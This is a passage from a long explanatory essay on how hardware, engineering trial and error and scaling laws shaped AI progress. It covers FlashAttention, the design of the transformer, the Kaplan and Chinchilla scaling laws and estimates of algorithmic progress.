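Tools also affect which ideas get a fair trial. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) takes its title from cases in which an idea beats its rivals because existing chips and software happen to suit it, regardless of its merits.

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices because the data had to pass through one narrow channel between the processor and its memory. Several groups built special parallel computers, mostly for logic-based programs, but the machines had too few customers to survive. She uses two experiments on recognising cats to show how much suitable chips helped. Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and a year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

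Hooker thinks programming languages also held neural networks back. AI researchers mostly used Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. This was probably a smaller obstacle than slow chips, since Bottou and LeCun built their neural network simulator, SN, on Lisp and trained a useful network with it.

Hooker also discusses capsule networks, which are image-recognition networks designed to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten convolutional networks on chips that suited them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. Her evidence shows convincingly that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that today's methods are worse than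 some neglected alternative.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware design, for example by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available. This is easier for ideas that already have a market. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods that many customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that if manufacturers optimise their chips for transformers, other ways of generating text may look worse than they are.

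Benchmarks cannot correct for the effect of the available tools, because they compare ideas as implemented with those tools. A benchmark contest in the 1990s would have been misleading about what large neural networks could do.

### FlashAttention and the cost of moving data

Most gains in this part of the field come from better engineering, but some come from careful reasoning about the hardware. One example involves attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different words. For each word, the program gives every word in the passage a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. A passage of 1,024 words requires a table of about a million weights.

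A GPU has a large main memory and small, roughly ten times faster memories beside its processors. Standard attention programs wrote the table of attention scores to the main memory and then read it back for the next step. Many researchers had tried to speed up attention with approximations that needed less arithmetic, but these often saved no time because moving the data took longer than the arithmetic.

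*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided storing the table at all. Suppose three words have unscaled weights of 1, 3 and 4, and the values to average are 10, 20 and 30. The weighted average is (10 + 60 + 120) ÷ 8 = 23.75. A program can process the first two words and keep only two totals, 4 for the weights and 70 for the weighted values. The third word raises these to 8 and 190, and dividing 190 by 8 gives the same average. FlashAttention works through the passage in blocks this way, inside the fast memory. For the backward pass, it recalculates the weights instead of fetching them.

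Dao and colleagues also calculated how much data each method must move. For a passage of *N* words, with *d* numbers per word and a fast memory that holds *M* numbers, the amounts grow in proportion to:

standard attention: *N*² + *Nd*

FlashAttention: *N*²*d*² / *M*

With *d* at 64 and room for about 50,000 numbers, *d*²/*M* is about one-twelfth. These formulas leave out constant factors but are roughly right. In a test on a version of the language model GPT-2, the amount of data moved fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Recalculation increased the arithmetic by 13 per cent, but the running time still fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this rate of growth for every size of fast memory.

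FlashAttention is a science-led improvement, but the science behind it is about computers rather than learning. An analysis of memory traffic showed why working in blocks and recalculating results, both established techniques in other kinds of computing, should help with attention. FlashAttention gives the same answers as standard attention, so it made transformers faster without adding to our understanding of what they learn.

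Engineers also have to repeat the analysis when the hardware changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast as their predecessors, but that other operations have not sped up as much. The exponential function, which turns scores into weights, became one of the bottlenecks, so the fourth version of FlashAttention replaces the chip's exponential operation with an approximation. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), Stashuk, Yu and Shah made attention another 7.3 per cent faster on average, though one of the four types of calculation they tested became slightly slower.

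### AI agents that write GPU code

In 2026 AI systems began to do some of this work well. Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and are unrelated to kernel methods. *CuTeGen* (April 2026) described the effect of AI coding agents on high-performance kernels as still limited. Its agent beat PyTorch's standard version on 76 of 209 tasks, compared with 45 for the best earlier system.

By August 2026, Luo, Li and colleagues had used general coding agents to write a kernel for part of a large language model, without writing any of the GPU code by hand (*Agentic Kernel Optimization*). The kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as a contest's baseline, slightly faster than the best entry in the category for people working with agents, which reached 1.68 times. In November, *Ask, Don't Equip* listed projects that had used agents to write kernels for whole production systems.

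The agents work largely by trial and error. Luo and colleagues had theirs write a kernel, check that its answers were correct, measure its speed and try again. This work suits agents because a computer can do both checks without human help. The results so far concern the speed of particular programs, and are little evidence of whether agents can find a new approach to the hardware, as Dao and colleagues did.

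## Was the transformer derived from theory or built for the hardware?

Attention, the operation that FlashAttention speeds up, began in 2014 as an addition to translation programs. Three years later, eight researchers at Google built a whole network, the transformer, around it. Unlike AlexNet's designers, they published a mathematical comparison of their design with its rivals, but it was mostly about computers rather than language.

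### Reading one word at a time

The best translation programs of the time used recurrent networks. Such a network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it after every word:

new state = *f*(old state, next word)

A recurrent network calculates its state at each word from its state at the previous word, so a sentence of 50 words takes 50 steps in a row, however many processing units the chip has. Developers can keep a GPU busier by training on many sentences at once, but they soon run out of memory if the sentences are long.

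Recurrent networks also have trouble learning connections between distant words. Backpropagation multiplies the slope by some factor at every step back through the sentence. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.5 per cent of the slope is left after 50 steps, so the first word hardly affects training. Sepp Hochreiter and others had analysed this problem by 2001. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces the problem but still reads one word at a time.

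### Attention as a repair for translation

Early neural translators compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was why these translators did badly on long sentences. Their program kept a separate list for every English word. Before producing each French word, it averaged these lists, giving the most weight to the English words it scored as most relevant, a method they called attention.

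To translate "the man" as "l'homme", a program has to use the word "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". The trained network put weight on both English words when it produced "l'". It also handled changes of word order. In translating "European Economic Area", it put weight first on "Area", to produce "zone", then on "Economic" and then on "European".

Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of human ones. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. With attention, a network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.5, and the one trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not get worse on sentences of 50 words or more.

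This work was fairly scientific, because the researchers proposed a cause for a failure, removed that cause, and saw the failure largely disappear. But people still disagreed about why attention helped. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found that networks without attention did surprisingly badly even when they could use information about the source sentence at every step. It suggested that attention might simply make networks easier to train.

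### How the transformer calculates attention

Bahdanau's network was still recurrent. The transformer removes the recurrence and uses attention within a sentence too, so every word can draw directly on every other. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network reading left to right has to carry "bank" through several steps before it reaches "river", which settles the meaning of "bank". A transformer can connect the two words in one step.

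The program multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned matrices to produce three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the word it is updating with the key of every word, and uses the results to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for all the words at once:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

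The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the words are "the", "river" and "bank", and the program is updating "bank", whose query is (1, 2, 0, 1). Since *d* is 4, it divides each score by 2.

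| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| river | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 8) |
| bank | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (4, 2) |

The weighted average of the values is about (1.07, 5.90), so the new numbers for "bank" are much closer to the value of "river" than to its own.

Dividing by √*d* rests on a small piece of theory. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent and random, with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives a score with variance *d*. Its typical size is therefore √*d*, which is 8 for the 64-number keys the Google team used. If two words' scores differ by 8, one word gets 99.97 per cent of the weight. The slope of that weight is then about 0.0003, compared with 0.25 when the scores are equal, so training can hardly change it. Dividing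 by 8 brings the typical size of a score back to 1.

Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that this is why unscaled scores cause trouble. They cite *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* as evidence that Bahdanau's scoring method, which uses a small network, beats unscaled multiplication when keys are large. That paper found a slight but consistent advantage for Bahdanau's method, but varying the key size from 128 to 1,024 numbers made little difference, so the paper only weakly supports the explanation.

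The Google team chose multiplication anyway because it suited the chips. It was much faster and took less memory in practice, since programmers had already written highly optimised code for multiplying matrices. The team used a bit of statistics to correct the method's main weakness.

Each layer of the transformer runs eight sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, so that a word can draw on different words for different purposes. A small conventional network then processes each word separately. One stack of six layers reads the source sentence, and another stack of six generates the translation. During training, the program already has the correct translation, so it can process all the words at once, as long as it hides later words from earlier ones. Once trained, the transformer still has to produce a new translation one word at a time.

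### What the design was meant to optimise

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types on three criteria. In their table, *n* is the number of words, *d* is now the length of each word's list of numbers, and *k* is the number of neighbouring words that a convolution combines.

| Type of layer | Calculation per layer | Steps in a row | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | *n*²*d* | constant | constant |
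| Recurrent | *nd*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *knd*² | constant | log *n* (to base *k*) |

The formulas show rates of growth and omit constant factors. For a sentence of 50 words, with each word represented by a list of 512 numbers, attention takes about 1.3 million units of calculation and a recurrent layer takes about 13 million. For a document of 5,000 words, attention takes about 12.8 billion and the recurrent layer about 1.3 billion. Translation programs handle one sentence at a time, so attention seemed to need less calculation for that task.

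The first column understates the transformer's computation because it leaves out the work of computing the queries, keys and values and of running the small network that follows, both of which also grow with *nd*². The stronger argument is in the second column, since attention suits a GPU's parallel units.

The third column gives the longest path, and here an existing theory of learning guided the design. Analysis of recurrent networks had shown why long paths make learning difficult, and attention makes every path short. That was a good reason to expect a transformer to learn distant connections more easily. But convolutional translators had also shortened the paths, and nobody could calculate from the table which design would translate best.

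### Results and ablations

The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German test after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier single network had scored 26.0, and the best combination of several networks 26.4. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, with about a sixth of the compute used to train the best earlier single network.

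The saving was not consistent across models and language pairs. On English–German, the larger transformer used slightly more compute than the best earlier single network. On English–French, it scored 41.8 with about a fifth of the compute of the single network with the closest score, but the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the earlier systems in the comparison.

The team also changed one part of the smaller transformer at a time and measured its score on a different English–German test.

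| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.8 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers per stack instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Wider network after attention | 26.2 |
| Learned word positions | 25.7 |

Depth and dropout were both familiar ingredients by then, and reducing the depth or removing dropout lowered performance more than going from eight attention heads to one. Attention ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine waves to mark each position. They chose sine waves because moving a fixed distance along the sentence always changes the waves in the same simple way, which might make relative positions easier to learn. But a network that learned its own position markers did practically as well. The designers kept the waves in case they helped with sentences longer than those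 in training.

### How the team worked

The transformer's designers recall speed as their main concern. Illia Polosukhin was working on answers to questions in Google's search engine, which has only milliseconds to respond. Jakob Uszkoreit had been trying since about 2014 to interest colleagues in networks built on attention alone. At a 2024 panel that BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, published in translation, he said that Google was generating training data much faster than its most advanced networks could train on it. Simpler networks often beat them because they could get through more of the data. By the test of the missing input, Google therefore lacked a good network that trained quickly.

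According to Uszkoreit, the first transformer was no better than an LSTM. Then Noam Shazeer overheard the team talking in a corridor, joined them, and wrote his own version of the program, which did much better. His colleagues later described his additions as "magic" and "alchemy". Aidan Gomez, an intern at the time, recalls the team trying every combination of components and says the final design came from very fast trial and error.

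In some of the most important trials, the team removed parts of the network. Ashish Vaswani told the panel that they started with a very basic design, added convolutions, and later took them out. In NVIDIA's account of the same event, Llion Jones says that they began discarding parts to see how much worse the network would get, and were surprised when it improved. This led to the paper's title. They would not have been surprised if they had worked out from theory that attention was enough.

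Vaswani and colleagues were still improving their results around the conference deadline in May 2017. The abstract they submitted reports 27.5 BLEU for English–German, nearly a point below the final figure.

Documents from 2017 support these accounts, all of which date from years later, when the inventors had become famous and may have remembered the history selectively. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants" and says that a faster codebase massively accelerated the research. In August 2017, Uszkoreit was already recommending the transformer as a much better fit for modern hardware.

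Shazeer made the most general claim about hardware in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, where he told Patel that "the algorithms are following the hardware", because arithmetic now takes very little time and energy while moving data still takes much more. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so a chip can use each number a thousand times. When Patel asked what AI would look like if moving data took less time and energy than arithmetic, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that it would rely much more on looking things up in very large memories. Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, summed up the transformer for chip designers by saying that information flows better along the sequence and that the model "Runs at MatMul Speed", meaning the speed of matrix multiplication.

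### Was attention an idea about language?

Some evidence suggests that theory played a part. The term "attention" comes from psychology, and Uszkoreit seems to think the mechanism is somewhat like the way people process language. Aligning words in two languages came from earlier translation research. The trained networks also do things that a linguist would recognise. In one of Uszkoreit's examples, "it" refers to an animal in one sentence and a street in another, which matters when translating into French because the two nouns have different genders. One attention head gave more weight to the right noun in each case. Vaswani and colleagues show other heads that seem to follow the structure of a sentence.

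But the team found these patterns by looking inside trained networks. They had not used linguistic theory to design a head for pronouns. Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted that the approach would work. According to BlockTempo, Vaswani decided while working on machine translation not to study complicated linguistic rules, because a model would learn them better through training than he could. Attention is a very general operation that lets a network find connections between words without the designer having to know which ones matter.

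The transformer is therefore mainly engineering-led. Its designers knew from analyzing its computation that it would use chips well, and the theory of long paths gave them some reason to expect better learning. Dao's group later used the same kind of computational analysis for FlashAttention. The transformer's designers found out how well it would translate and which parts it needed by building it.

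### Was the transformer necessary?

A later experiment suggests that attention without recurrence was not the main reason for the transformer's high scores. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), including Jones and Parmar from the transformer team, pointed out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that each new translation design had come with training and modelling techniques that could work in other designs. They added some of these to a recurrent network, and it beat the transformer on both English–French and English–German. Hybrids of the two designs did better still.

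According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), this recurrent network took its use of several attention heads and a way of stabilising training from the transformer, and its design traded efficiency for accuracy. It shows that recurrent networks could still compete on quality in 2018, but with more computation. NVIDIA reports that Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have continued on steam, but with more trouble.

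Theorists have since explained one of the transformer's advantages more exactly. Suppose a program must read two lists of names and decide whether any name is on both. A recurrent network has to store the first list in its state, which has a fixed size, so the task takes less memory if the shorter list comes first. A transformer can compare each name in the second list with all those in the first. A 2024 analysis, quoted in Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, proves how the memory required depends on the order. In the same study, repeating the text in the prompt let recurrent networks use the first reading to select what to store on the second. This raised the scores of 16 recurrent language models by an average of 11 points across six tasks.

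This explains why looking back is useful, and it also suggested how to improve the rivals. But it came seven years after the transformer, and it does not explain why a trained transformer generalises as well as it does.

### From translation to almost everything

The original paper contained a sign that the design was not specific to translation. With little adaptation, a transformer learned to analyse the grammar of English sentences and beat all but one of the earlier systems in the comparison, some of which were designed specially for the task.

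In 2018 OpenAI and Google each built a language model from half of the transformer. OpenAI's Alec Radford built GPT from the half that generates text and trained it to predict the next word. Google built BERT from the half that processes input text and trained it to fill in hidden words. It began using BERT in search in 2019. Neither model needed translated sentences for training, so both could learn from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful.

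Shazeer was also training transformers on Wikipedia in 2018. His keynote includes the text two of them generated from the title "Abraham Lincoln". The text from a model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as an "American voodoo activist". The text from one with 5 billion described him as a lawyer and politician who became president in March 1861, though it listed him as the 19th president instead of the 16th.

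The transformer's designers planned from the start to try it on images, audio and video. A program can cut a picture into small squares and treat each square as a word, and the same approach works for pieces of sound. Jones told the panel that the team had not predicted how well this would work for images.

### Rivals and hybrids in 2026

The transformer's main weakness has turned out to be the computation and memory that attention needs for long passages. Doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons, and a model that generates text has to store the keys and values of everything it has processed. This did not matter much for sentences of 50 words, but users now give language models whole books and large collections of code.

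Several groups have therefore returned to recurrent designs, with states that a GPU can calculate in parallel during training. One that Latent Space describes reached 99 per cent of a transformer's quality with 360 million parameters and 96 per cent with 1.3 billion. Those were small models even in 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how such designs would perform at the size of current models.

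In 2026 the transformer is still the basis of language models. Its rivals have made more progress as parts of hybrids than as replacements, because hybrids keep some attention layers, which can retrieve earlier text precisely. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use full attention in about a quarter of their layers and a recurrent method that needs less computation in the rest.

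Gomez said in 2024 that the world needs something better than the transformer, and that he was uneasy about how little the design had changed. Jones thinks a successor would have to be clearly better, because a slightly better design would not move the whole industry. The hardware lottery that Hooker describes now favours the transformer, which makes it harder to replace.

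## How much progress came from scale, and are scaling laws science?

Shazeer's two Wikipedia models of 2018 shared a basic design, but the one with 150 times as many parameters wrote far better text. Developers wanted to know how much more they could gain from larger models, and they needed to know before training one, because a company can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

### Two ways to spend the same compute

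A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The usual measure of its error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

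loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. An infinitely large model trained on unlimited data would still have a loss of *E*, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss added by limited data.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For each token, the forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass needs twice as many operations. A fixed compute budget therefore fixes the product of *N* and *D*, and the developer has to decide how to divide the budget between model size and training data.

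In 2021 Google's DeepMind laboratory built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The table compares Gopher with a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. The table uses the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted to Hoffmann's data: *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

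| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Smaller model | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.081 | 0.080 | 1.978 |

Both models take about 5 × 10²³ operations to train. Gopher has a small penalty for its size but a large one for its lack of data. The difference in loss is small, but by the same formula a developer who kept Gopher's proportions would need about twice as much compute to reach a loss of 1.978.

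### From Baidu to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for such regularities. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on pieces of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size. This took roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data.

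Surprisingly, the measured exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, while theorists had mostly derived −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data halves the error. Translation had an exponent of about −0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times the data. Better model designs lowered the whole error curve but did not seem to make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues recommended more data and compute as a less risky way to make progress than new designs, which they said often depend on "unreliable epiphany".

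These curves showed the effect of more data but not the error of a particular model. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) identified this gap and tried to predict error from both dataset size and model size.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI then studied transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5 per cent when nothing else limited the model's performance. The network's shape hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

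The advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" on how to use compute was more influential. The paper recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but trained on fewer tokens.

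Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. All three of their estimation methods implied that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportions. They calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

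This was a real prediction, because the largest runs in one of the three methods had used about half a per cent of Gopher's compute. But it was tested only once, since DeepMind had only two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla also benefited from an improved training rule as well as from the new proportions.

### Why Kaplan's exponents were wrong

Kaplan's group found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, whereas Hoffmann's group found a power of about 0.5. Hoffmann's group suspected that the difference came from how Kaplan's group had lowered the step size during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They imitated Kaplan's procedure, then corrected it one piece at a time.

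| Procedure | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, before adjusting for batch size | 0.84 |
| + counting the work of the last layer | 0.71 |
| + a shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| + step sizes that fall over each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned to each model size, with no fall in step size | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model calculates a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. This takes a small share of a large model's compute but most of a tiny model's, so leaving it out made the small models seem to need much less compute than they did. During the warm-up at the start of training, the step size gradually rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps for every model, so small models had to train on more text than they needed just to get past it. Small models also processed about half a million tokens per step, which left them with only a few hundred steps. Kaplan's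 group knew about this last problem, and their attempt to adjust for it had lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

Hoffmann's explanation thus accounted for very little of the discrepancy. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of it to how Kaplan's group counted parameters, which left out those that represent the vocabulary. In both analyses, the group's models were small enough for such details to distort the slope.

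Hoffmann's group made mistakes too. They published their formula with β rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which spoiled the fit, and the program that fitted the constants had stopped too early. The formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the group's other two methods gave about 20 and they had trained Chinchilla at 20. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered the errors by reading 240 data points off the colours in a published graph. Their corrected formula also gives about 20.

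People found all these errors by measuring again or comparing fits. In 2020 there was no theory OpenAI could have used to tell that 0.73 was wrong, and developers spent two years building models that were too large for their data.

### A law without a derivation

Scaling laws are science in the sense of systematic experiment, by the distinctions used for steam engines. They resemble Smeaton's trials, but are more useful than a list of which changes helped, because a developer can use them to predict the result of an untried training run. They are not yet an explanatory theory. Simon and colleagues compare them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists also found as patterns in measurements and explained later.

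The calculation is reliable only near the conditions already measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different ranges can have different slopes. Kaplan's formulas contradicted each other if extended far enough. Beyond roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula for compute predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. Kaplan and colleagues realised that their laws must fail by that point, but thought it was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than a trillion tokens.

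Theorists have tried to derive the exponents in several ways, one of which starts from the geometry of the data. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions. If the error is proportional to that distance, it falls as the amount of data to the power −1/*d*. Data that vary in many independent ways would therefore give the small exponents that people measure.

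Another approach assumes that language consists of many separate facts and skills, a few common and most rare. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.35, and a model has learned the *n* most common. The share of occasions that call for a skill it lacks then falls roughly as 1/*n*^0.35, and 0.35 is close to the measured exponent for model size. But this result depends on assuming the right distribution of skills, and the argument won't explain much until someone measures that distribution independently.

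Simon and colleagues list these and other candidates, and say that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents from the data and the design before training. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also calls the reason for the power law unclear. Theory contributed to the form of the law by giving Hoffmann's group a reason to split the loss into three terms. It also suggested exponents of about 1/2 for simple networks, but the group had to measure the actual values that developers needed, which were 0.34 and 0.28.

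### Lower loss and particular abilities

Customers usually care about what a model can do rather than its average loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as economic growth figures do not show which technologies produced the growth.

Chinchilla's exam results show how loosely a model's loss can be related to its performance. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent to Gopher's 37. It was also no less likely than Gopher to produce toxic text. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 per cent on MMLU by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. The scaling law alone could not have been used to correct the forecast, because it doesn't predict exam scores.

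Loss and benchmark scores sometimes disagree. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two ways of building a model and found that the later one had lower loss on unseen text but did worse on their benchmarks at the largest budget they tried. They thought noise in the benchmarks might be the cause. Lower loss generally goes with better abilities, so developers can forecast the general direction of progress, but they can be much less confident about when a model will be able to do a given task.

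### How much better did the methods get?

Between 2012 and 2023, language models improved because developers used far more compute and because they used it better. To separate the two causes, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried fitting a scaling law to the results of 231 models on standard passages of text. Their law counted each year of better methods as a fixed percentage increase in both parameters and data. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given score about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. They also found that the growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

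Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain in that estimate at about 22,000-fold and tried to identify its sources. They took a small modern transformer, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, including the gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, they came to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold.

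They next trained a series of models of each type, the largest with 29 million parameters, and compared how fast the loss fell with compute. After subtracting the part that no model can remove, they fitted these exponents:

- LSTM: 0.067
- transformer with four later improvements reversed: 0.089
- modern transformer: 0.093

The later improvements hardly changed the slope, but replacing the LSTM with the transformer did. Going by these slopes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. That advantage was 8-fold at the start of the measured range and 29-fold further along it. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers scaled in Kaplan's proportions is 352-fold. Switching to Chinchilla's proportions multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by a further 2.6, for a total of about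 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they are easiest to divide up on a logarithmic scale, where the switches to transformers and to Chinchilla's proportions make up 88 per cent of the total.

The precise total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the difference between the two slopes is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the small-scale measurements are right. The factor of 3.7 relies on Hoffmann's original rounded constants and assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Chinchilla's. The finding that most of the gain comes from a very few changes is more reliable, because it held under the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

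Neither their experiments nor Ho's separate out the effect of text quality. Patel and Han combined seven ways of building a model with seven public collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued for this conclusion. All seven model designs are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the biggest design change, the move to transformers itself. Patel and Han also suspect that large models benefit less from careful text selection, and that design work has mainly been valuable for stopping large training runs from failing. Still, much of what people had counted as progress in algorithms was probably progress in choosing training text. One recent collection, for example, relied on a program trained to predict which web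 pages would improve a model's scores.

### When ideas and compute multiply each other

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on how much compute the developer has. It cuts the compute required by perhaps 8-fold on a small compute budget and by a factor of hundreds on a 2023 budget. Credit would be easy to assign if the transformer always halved the compute required. But the larger gain needed both the people who designed the transformer and the people who paid for the chips, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

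The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all share one further improvement, which doubles their efficiency at every size. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the 63 per cent comes entirely from increasing scale.

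A single annual rate hides all this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that several well-known estimates agree on a gain of three or four times a year even though they measure different things, some about training and one about running a finished model. Forecasters still use such rates. For example, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI's effects on the economy, multiplies compute by an efficiency factor, which, according to its own description, misses improvements whose value varies with scale.

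Scale also affects which ideas people can find. An improvement that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a group with few chips could discard it. This favours trial and error by rich companies over reasoning by anyone else, unless theorists learn to predict how a design's performance will change with scale.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scale in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but then a general method that could use more computing power overtook their programs. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, and speech recognition improved when statistics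 replaced knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computing power grows.

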